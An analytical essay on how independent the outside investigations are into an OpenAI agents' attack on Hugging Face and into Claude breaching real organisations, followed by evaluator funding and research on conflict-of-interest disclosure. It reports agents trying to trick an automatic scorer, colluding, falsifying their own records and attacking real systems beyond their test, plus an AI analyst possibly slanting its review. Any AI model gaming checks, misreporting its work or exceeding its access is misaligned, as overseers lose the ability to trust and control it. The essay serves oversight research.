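The investigators also corrected the account of the agents' motive. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task in the test. They mistakenly believed that an automatic scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gave this correction prominence. OpenAI's summary contains both accounts of the motive. It called looking up solutions online "a primary driver"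 of the incident, but explained further down that many agents had already had the right answer for days.

This correction matters because companies rely on automatic scoring to train and check their models. Agents that study the scorer in order to trick it threaten that whole method, while looking up answers spoils only one test. But OpenAI's first version had been public for five weeks before the correction appeared. The day after the correction, Jackson and Ford (2026) published *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, a long critique of the investigation, in the AI newsletter Transformer. They still wrote that the agents had attacked Hugging Face "to obtain the answers".

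### The terms OpenAI set

The three investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood, which researches AI safety. The original plan was for one two-day visit to OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total.

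OpenAI chose the period that the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The company said the period began on the day a model first gained administrator access to the shared internal system and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those limits are reasonable for a study of that attack, but they excluded the first message boards in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. In practice, nearly all the records that the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Every warning that OpenAI has admitted missing before the attack came before 7 July.

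They had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the nature of the test contributed to their behaviour. The first six closely resemble questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh.

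The agreement left out three other topics from METR's proposal: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training and could be addressed. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and remediation plans.

All three dropped topics bear on whether the cause was isolated or systemic. OpenAI asked the only direct question about a cause, which was whether the test had contributed. That was a fair question, and the answer was yes. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. But an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents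 to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took requests from one another so readily. The investigators could not follow this promising lead about a systemic cause because training was out of scope.

To its credit, OpenAI reported in its summary that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. But OpenAI alone explained why its agents behaved as they did, and the investigators had no mandate to check the explanation. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, although OpenAI saw drafts of theirs.

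The investigators had no access to the main model, which ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. These were sensible precautions with a dangerous system, but they prevented outsiders from rerunning the agents under different conditions to test an explanation. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request data, with OpenAI deciding what to provide.

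Their access was otherwise very good. They read the agents' raw reasoning, which companies rarely show outsiders, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the records it gave them, and they noticed no sign that it had.

METR does not take payment for such assessments, but it accepts free use of a company's models. The team used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's in six days. This free use is a much weaker inducement than a fee because the investigators could not keep it as personal income. But it made them depend on OpenAI in practice, because the company also controlled how fast they could work. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) per minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last.

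OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report except the general scope and terms of the investigators' work. It removed what it regarded as trade secrets, including some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them into the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

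They had one useful protection against abuse of this right. A statement at the top of the report tells readers whether OpenAI removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe. Here they wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing "important to our conclusions". That is somewhat reassuring, but their conclusions could only concern the seven questions.

Unlike Quinn Emanuel, which examined Cruise's people and not its cars, METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's agents and not its people. None of the seven questions covers who received the warning of 27 June, why the on-call staff advised carrying on, or why leaders handling the July outage did not know what responders had learned about the message board a week before. OpenAI is reviewing those matters itself. Outside lawyers and CrowdStrike, a security company retained to assist the lawyers, helped with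 its wider response, but OpenAI chose and engaged both.

### What the last visit changed

On their first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent. They asked for more, and OpenAI gave them about 200 others and a full copy of the message board, which arrived late on the final day. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

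Two days later the investigators proposed a much broader set of data, but told OpenAI they were willing to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to go ahead, saying it would need substantial extra time to put the data together. On their second visit the investigators worked with the same 285 or so transcripts. To find out how much they were missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agents behind only three of these. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

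The company then invited them back a third time and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts. They already had some of these, so the total came to about 1,300. When they repeated the test, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author.

The larger set changed the investigators' conclusions as well as their confidence. Greenblatt wrote afterwards, in a post that Jackson and Ford quote, that their understanding of what had happened and of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on the last visit. With almost all the transcripts, the investigators could see who had written and read each message and follow the large joint projects from which the attack had grown. They discovered that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records, which affected about 7% of the transcripts. They also found that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage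 in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

The way OpenAI selected the first transcripts may have contributed to these mistakes. It had searched for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, which is a natural way to find the worst behaviour but yields plenty of the attack and much less of what led up to it. Such a selection can mislead even if nobody hid anything. OpenAI selected the final set with a simple search for any agent that had used the message board, which was close to what the investigators had proposed.

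OpenAI tripled the length of the investigation and confirmed that its own data covered less than a third of the activity, which a company that wanted to bury the truth would not have done. But if it had kept to the original two days, the same respected investigators would have published a report on the same terms, with a substantially different account of what the agents were trying to do. The investigators' readiness to say publicly what data was missing probably helped them get more of it. OpenAI had declined to assemble the broader data when they asked for it, and offered a fuller set after they submitted a draft stating that they had seen only a minority of the activity.

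### Using an OpenAI model to investigate OpenAI's models

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for three people to read in six days. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and tried to check its work by hand. The model wrote well over a thousand pages, and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

Some of the problems were ordinary errors. The model missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. It also invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most such mistakes, and they expect there are others they have not caught.

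More seriously, the errors may lean in one direction. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models in the incident, running about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive, and a second copy's review suggested that the first had been too harsh. The investigators worried that their examples might therefore make the agents look more innocent and better coordinated than they were. Only the first of these biases would suit OpenAI.

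They also could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. They saw no instance of this, but doubted they would have noticed one. The risk was probably small here, because the agents had mostly been trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than people. It would be much larger in an incident where agents were trying to deceive the humans in charge of them.

A model from another developer would have been a useful check, at least on a sample. Hugging Face had needed a different model for another reason. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safety filters blocked them, so they used GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face makes a business of hosting such models, so it stands to benefit from this account, but METR's team also ran into filters until OpenAI switched them off. Using another developer's model would still have left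 the investigators short of time. They ran twelve automated searches across all the transcripts but did not have time to read much of what several of them produced, including the search for agents evading security checks.

### The authors' note about their own judgement

The authors explain in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

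These authors admitted that their conflict of interest had affected what they wrote, whereas authors normally admit only that a conflict exists. The admission goes against their own interest because it gives critics their best argument, and this makes the rest of their account of their methods easier to believe.

It is less helpful to a reader who wants to correct for the effect, because the report does not identify which judgement calls it means and OpenAI had many opportunities to influence the text. OpenAI gave feedback or redactions at least four times between 2 and 24 August, which led to changes in the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, as well as corrections. Changes in emphasis are hard for outsiders to check. For example, the finding that the earlier transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity appears in an appendix, more than 70 pages into the report. There is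 a good reason to put it there, since the final analysis mostly used the fuller set, but an author who wanted to spare OpenAI embarrassment would have done the same.

The motive was also respectable. If a harsh report leads companies to deny outsiders access, the public will learn less about the next incident, and that could matter more than the tone of this report. But a bias affects a report in the same way whether it comes from concern for the public or from money. The stake here is access, and losing it would hurt METR as well as the public.

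The damage seems to have been limited, because the authors contradicted OpenAI's original account of the motive, published the number of agents, and listed the weaknesses of their own work at length. They also thanked OpenAI repeatedly and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". This praise is weak evidence about OpenAI, because the authors had told readers they wanted to encourage companies to do the same again.

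### Was it independent?

OpenAI described the work as an "independent investigation". Jackson and Ford credited the company with inviting researchers they called some of the most respected in their field. But they objected that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". They thought three people and six days were hopelessly inadequate for an incident of this size, and pointed out that the company would also decide what to do about the findings.

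Some readers went further and argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. OpenAI could cut the text and refuse to invite the same people next time, while telling the public that outsiders had investigated. These readers thought the investigators had lent their reputations to a process they did not control, and should have withdrawn publicly when OpenAI kept the earlier events out of scope.

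The critics are right about the terms of the investigation. Of the six points of influence, OpenAI controlled scope, the choice of investigator and access to evidence. It also kept for itself the explanation of how training had contributed to the behaviour, and it strongly influenced the wording. The investigators were free to reach their own conclusions on seven questions and to tell readers about the limits. Calling the investigation as a whole "independent" is therefore misleading, though the word fairly describes those conclusions.

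It would still have been a mistake for METR and Redwood to withdraw, because the only detailed accounts would then have come from OpenAI and from a victim that had mistaken hundreds of agents for one. HiddenLayer, a security firm, did not need OpenAI's permission for its analysis because it used records of the attack that anyone could reach on the internet. But those records covered only a narrow window within a single day, which was far too little to reveal what 1,200 agents had been doing all week.

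The investigators' strongest defence is that early access, even on poor terms, let them publish facts that nobody else had. Their findings about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July deserve a good deal of trust, with some caution about individual anecdotes that a model selected and summarised. The findings contain almost no evidence about whether OpenAI behaved responsibly, though OpenAI's use of the word "independent" could easily lead readers to assume otherwise.

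Cotra seems to share much of the critics' concern. The day after publication, Jackson and Ford reported her view that the public should not have to rely on companies to voluntarily bring in investigators or share data. The next incident of this kind could be larger, and the company responsible, whether OpenAI or another, would again be free not to bring in investigators.

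## The terms and funding of outside evaluators at AI companies

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and one of OpenAI's main competitors, started searching the records of its own hacking tests two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A day later it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Like OpenAI, Anthropic turned to METR, which had already reviewed Anthropic's work several times and usually disclosed the terms.

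### Anthropic's account of its incidents

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in test environments run by Irregular, an outside firm, had left the connection open. Neither company had noticed the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them either, so the incidents would probably have stayed unknown if OpenAI had not disclosed its own.

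Anthropic acknowledged this and commended OpenAI for publishing. But it ended the post with a list of ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, the first being that it had found them through "a proactive review". It also judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", which mostly blames the test setup rather than what Claude was willing to do. That was the more convenient explanation for a company that sells Claude, and some of the evidence in the same post weighs against it. In four runs against one organisation, the oldest of the three models worked out that the target was real and carried on.

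A month later, Anthropic had changed its explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, still described an operational failure but added two alignment failures: motivated reasoning, in that Claude may have explained away signs that it was on the real internet, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal. Anthropic also suspected that flawed training exercises, which had rewarded models for cheating, were partly responsible. It had flagged more than 10% of its exercises for various faults during a month-long freeze in the spring, and it admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms. These admissions go against the company's interest, and they trace the cause much further back than a network setting. OpenAI made a similar admission about training in August. In both cases, the company's own account is the only evidence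 available to outsiders.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, added a fourth incident, from January. The July search had relied on AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering material for METR, so METR's involvement improved the public record before METR had published anything. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as severe. The wider search is less reassuring than its size suggests, because Claude was judging transcripts of Claude and an AI search had already missed one incident.

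Anthropic first mentioned talks with METR on 30 July. By 9 September the two had signed an agreement that gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, although OpenAI reached its agreement only eight days after its first disclosure. Anthropic also said in July that METR might be able to run the models involved, which the investigators at OpenAI could not do with the main model.

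METR does not seem to have published its findings yet. On 5 December, about twelve weeks after Anthropic announced the agreement, METR's home page featured the Hugging Face investigation and other work on Anthropic, but no report on the Claude incidents. The page does not list all of METR's work, and the word "initial" suggests both sides thought the work might take longer. For now, readers have to rely mostly on Anthropic for an explanation of why Claude attacked those organisations.

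### From a veto to redactions

Anthropic's control over METR's other publications has varied a good deal, even within one autumn. On 1 September, METR (2026) published a short evaluation of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. METR had ten working days to run its own tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. Anthropic could edit METR's first draft before METR approved the final text, and readers cannot tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

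Anthropic had even more power over a review that METR published on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have redacted any part of their text or vetoed it. They had seen only the internal version of the risk report. They stated that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after its feedback but did not change any conclusions.

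A company's power to block publication of a review matters even if it is never used, because readers see only the reviews the company has allowed out. A series of published reviews without redactions could mean that the company tolerates criticism, or that the harshest reviews never came out. There is no sign that Anthropic has ever blocked a review, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if it had.

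This review was already out of date on METR's terms when it appeared. On 14 October, METR had published a statement of its approach to risk assessment, under which it can tell readers whether a company has used its redaction rights and whether any finding depends significantly on what the company removed. The next day, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the six team members could use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic could not veto publication. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI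 Tools* (2026).

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Company data, one interview, ten working days with the model | Review and edit it | METR approved the edited version |
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | The internal risk report only | Veto it or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes |
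| Assessment of research speed, 5 November | Internal data and staff interviews over eleven weeks | Redact anything non-public | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |
| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would | Require some redactions, with no reported veto | These terms are meant for later work |

Access improved over these weeks and the veto was dropped, but Anthropic kept the power to redact. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. This is sensible, but Hugging Face has a stake in the subject, since Anthropic's announcement lists it among the evaluators Anthropic may engage.

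### What a redaction summary can tell a reader

METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was a hard test of its new approach. It estimates how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment, holding some fifteen interviews between 12 August and 29 October. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

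Like the Hugging Face report, METR's assessment opened with a redaction summary. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions, in order to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

That reason is plausible. Details of how a leading company speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors, and publishing them could accelerate a race that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just asked the industry to slow down. The timing was also commercially sensitive. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later that month. It is hard to say how the planned sale would affect what the company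 chose to disclose, because rapid progress might attract some investors but worry others, as well as regulators.

According to the summary, METR relied mainly on evidence other than its published numbers. METR's analysis of benchmark scores puts the speed-up at 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Readers who saw only these figures could easily assume they were the main evidence, and might think METR overconfident in settling on "about twice". METR also added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

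But readers still cannot check whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. This is a serious limitation because, by METR's account, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

A redaction summary also covers only what a company cut from the evaluator's text. It doesn't cover evidence that the evaluator never received or changes of tone made after the company's feedback, and it may not cover what the company left out of its own report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR noted that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A redaction summary can therefore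 show no problems even when the public has seen very little of the evidence behind the company's argument.

The November summary does make METR's other summaries more believable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. That assurance would be weak evidence if METR gave it every time. But in November METR published an embarrassing summary about a company it depends on for access, which suggests it would have done the same earlier if necessary.

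### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

Anthropic has given METR access to material that the public has not seen. It shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and an unredacted report for a review published in March (METR, 2026). After the pilot, METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Even so, it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic at least twice in 2026.

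The first disagreement concerned the February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

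Anthropic was expected to revise the report in response, so METR published separate reviews of the original and the planned revision, and recommended the first review to readers. This precaution is useful because if an evaluator reviews only the corrected version, the public never learns what the company got wrong on its own.

The second disagreement, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was about the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself.

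Anthropic's private wording was less confident than its public wording. Brinsa (2026) compared the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, using METR's review. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI, but not yet a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

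The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible as a measurement, and Anthropic's public sentence may well have been true. But the company left out a doubt that mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold. This is a clear example of a company's stake affecting its wording, and the public knows about it only because METR had read the private version and Anthropic let it describe how the two versions differed.

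Both times, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low but criticised how the company had supported or described it. METR may have been right about the risk, but neither disagreement shows whether Anthropic would let an evaluator publish a finding that one of its models was too dangerous to use.

### Fees, credits and donors

METR is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. When METR uses these tokens to investigate the company that supplied them, they resemble the desk and records that any auditor needs. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering. It would otherwise have to pay for those tokens or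 do without them, so they are a donation in kind, which a company could withdraw.

Apollo Research, another group that tests advanced AI models, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluation should follow the model of larger, established industries, and that evaluators should be paid a fair market price until something better is available. It refuses any fee that depends on the result. It also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, outside its contracts with them. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must step aside from evaluating it.

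Apollo's fixed fee removes the reward for any particular finding, but an evaluator that wants another contract still has a reason not to upset the client. METR has no fee to lose, but its free tokens for general research look rather like the miscellaneous grants that Apollo turns down. Who pays can affect findings as well as appearances. An experiment with auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat found that changing who chose and paid them changed what they reported.

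METR bars donations from company employees but not from investors. Two of the supporters listed on its website have ties to early investors in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, a co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, took part in it. These connections do not show that either man has influenced METR's findings. METR also lists many donors without an obvious link to an AI developer, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The list doesn't include amounts, so readers cannot tell how much METR depends on any one donor.

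### Careers, friendships and the evaluators' replies

People often move between organizations in this small field. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote the October review that Anthropic could have vetoed, used to work at OpenAI. METR's staff list now includes Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood's chief scientist when he investigated the Hugging Face incident with two METR employees. These moves give evaluators expertise that would be hard to get elsewhere. But evaluators may then be judging former colleagues or a possible future employer, and two organizations that work together on an evaluation may be less independent of each other than they appear.

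*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR as a whole would probably have to recuse itself if similar rules applied to its employees. METR's stated policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Gyges's evidence comes from this disclosure, which does not remove the social ties.

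Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and a bank has no such power over its supervisors. Anthropic's own definition of independence requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly well. It is less clear how a team working on Anthropic's premises, with its equipment and at its invitation, meets the operational part.

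Other critics suspect evaluators of a different bias. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some had come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of its members consider advanced AI a threat to humanity, so these ties would tend to make evaluators overstate the risks, while friendships with company staff would tend to make them understate them. The two biases do not cancel out neatly, because an evaluator could exaggerate the danger from AI in general and still be too lenient towards a particular company whose employees it knows and trusts.

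METR replies that accurate and impartial assessment is its highest priority, and that independent funding helps protect it. METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to check. Accountants can vouch for a set of books because they agree on what the books should contain, but AI evaluators lack such a standard and can offer only a judgement. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that people with other views can argue about it. Six weeks later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic without most of the evidence that had persuaded it.

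## Laboratory experiments on advisers who disclose a conflict

Like METR, people in medicine, finance and academia rely on disclosure to deal with conflicts of interest, on the theory that readers who know about a stake can allow for it. This works only if readers know how much to allow for, and if disclosing the stake doesn't change what authors write. Psychologists and economists have tested both conditions by paying volunteers to advise one another.

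### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to estimate the value of six jars of coins, which held between $10.01 and $27.06. Some of the students were advisers, who examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote a suggested value on a form. The experimenter shuffled the forms and handed one to each advisee, who then saw the jar from about three feet away for about ten seconds and wrote an estimate. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same name gives the full results.

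Advisees earned $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value, and less the further off they were. Advisers' pay depended on which of three conditions they were in. In one, they were paid on the same scale as the advisees, so both sides wanted an accurate estimate, and advisees could read this on the form. In the other two, advisers earned more the further the advisee overshot, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. Advisees in one of these conflict conditions knew nothing about the arrangement, while those in the other saw it disclosed in large bold type under the suggested value.

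All the advisers also recorded a private best guess and earned a bonus if it was accurate, so what they believed can be compared with what they wrote.

| Average per jar (true value $18.16) | Same interests, disclosed | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private guess | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advisee's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
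| Size of advisee's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Advisee's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

The effect on advisers was clearer. Those with a conflict suggested $4 more when the form disclosed it, although their private guesses hardly changed. They knowingly exaggerated by $7.10 with disclosure, compared with $3.32 without it. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

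Advisees also discounted the advice too little. With disclosure, the advice rose by $4 but the gap between the advice and their estimates widened by only about $2.50, so their estimates rose when they should have fallen. The evidence for this result is weaker, because neither the wider gap nor the higher estimates were statistically significant. The advisees' errors did grow significantly, but their loss of 34 cents per jar narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, as did the advisers' gain of 36 cents.

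The experiment was also flawed because most people undervalue jars of coins, and even advisers with no reason to mislead anyone suggested too little. A modest exaggeration could therefore make the advice more accurate, and an advisee who sensibly discounted the advice could end up further from the truth. With disclosure, the average estimate of $18.14 was almost exactly right, even though individual estimates were less accurate than without disclosure.

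### House prices and a replication

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports several follow-up studies. In the main one, which Cain's dissertation also describes, 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Guesses about houses were much better than guesses about coins. Advisers knew the houses' tax valuations and the prices of similar homes nearby, kept the same advisee for all four rounds, and wrote out the disclosure by hand so that nobody could overlook it.

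The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. This time advisees discounted the advice significantly more after a disclosure, by about $14,000 more, but the advice was about $19,000 higher. Advisees earned 87 cents per house with disclosure and $1.37 without it. Their estimates were again higher with disclosure, but again not significantly.

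One reason people discount conflicted advice too little may be anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Cain reports a test in which 112 students answered questions such as what the population of the United States is, after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The figures strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no detectable difference.

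Sunita Sah, who has worked with both Cain and Loewenstein, published a direct replication of the house experiment in 2019, with slight changes for the advisees. Sah had also published experiments in which disclosure reduced bias, and wanted to understand why the results differed. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose. But Sah found little or no support for the idea that disclosure led advisees to make higher estimates, make larger errors or discount the advice more. Sah wrote that the original study hadn't found these effects either, though Cain's dissertation does report the increase in discounting. When Sah combined the data from both studies, advisees earned less with disclosure than without it.

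FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records Sah's study as a successful replication. That is fair, since the study confirmed that disclosure can make advisers exaggerate, but it did not confirm that disclosure misleads readers.

### Why advisers exaggerate more

Cain and his co-authors proposed two explanations. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect a warned audience to discount it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, admit that this may not make much logical sense, because a purely selfish adviser would already be exaggerating as much as was profitable. The explanation makes more sense for an adviser who had been holding back. In one of the 2011 studies, many of the advisers who changed their advice because of disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group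 toned their advice down because they expected advisees to dismiss anything too obviously inflated.

The other explanation is moral licensing, in which people feel free to act worse because they have already done something that seems honest. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict may feel that the advisee has had fair warning and is now responsible for the outcome. In another of the 2011 studies, people judged deliberately misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. Loewenstein and colleagues call this strong evidence for moral licensing. It is good evidence that people think disclosure partly excuses bias, but people who judge biased advice less harshly may not give it themselves.

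The general theory of moral licensing is also in doubt, partly because of work by Moore, who co-wrote the coin-jar study. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) reports online replications of experiments chosen at random from the published literature, with two and a half times as many participants as the originals. Most of these experiments involved acts such as recalling a good deed or buying a green product, not disclosing a conflict. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but in 8% of the replications. Another 20% of the replications showed the opposite, with good behaviour leading to more good behaviour.

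Licensing may depend on having an audience. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, licensing was moderately strong when participants were observed (about half a standard deviation) and absent when they were not. That might explain why so many online replications failed. Disclosure always has an audience, so licensing could still affect advisers who disclose, although the coin-jar advisers were anonymous. Sah's replication of the extra exaggeration doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

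### Pressure on the advisee

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice, one with prizes worth more than twice as much on average as the other's. Some advisers got a prize draw of their own only if the advisee picked the worse die. When these advisers recommended the worse die, 52% of advisees complied if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% complied if the adviser had disclosed it. Advisees who were told about the conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it.

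Some of this pressure to follow advice comes from not wanting to seem unhelpful once the adviser has disclosed an interest. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, studied a different source, the worry that turning down advice will look like an accusation. A patient who declines to join a drug trial might just dislike risk, but if the doctor has just mentioned a referral fee, refusing can suggest that the patient thinks the doctor is corrupt.

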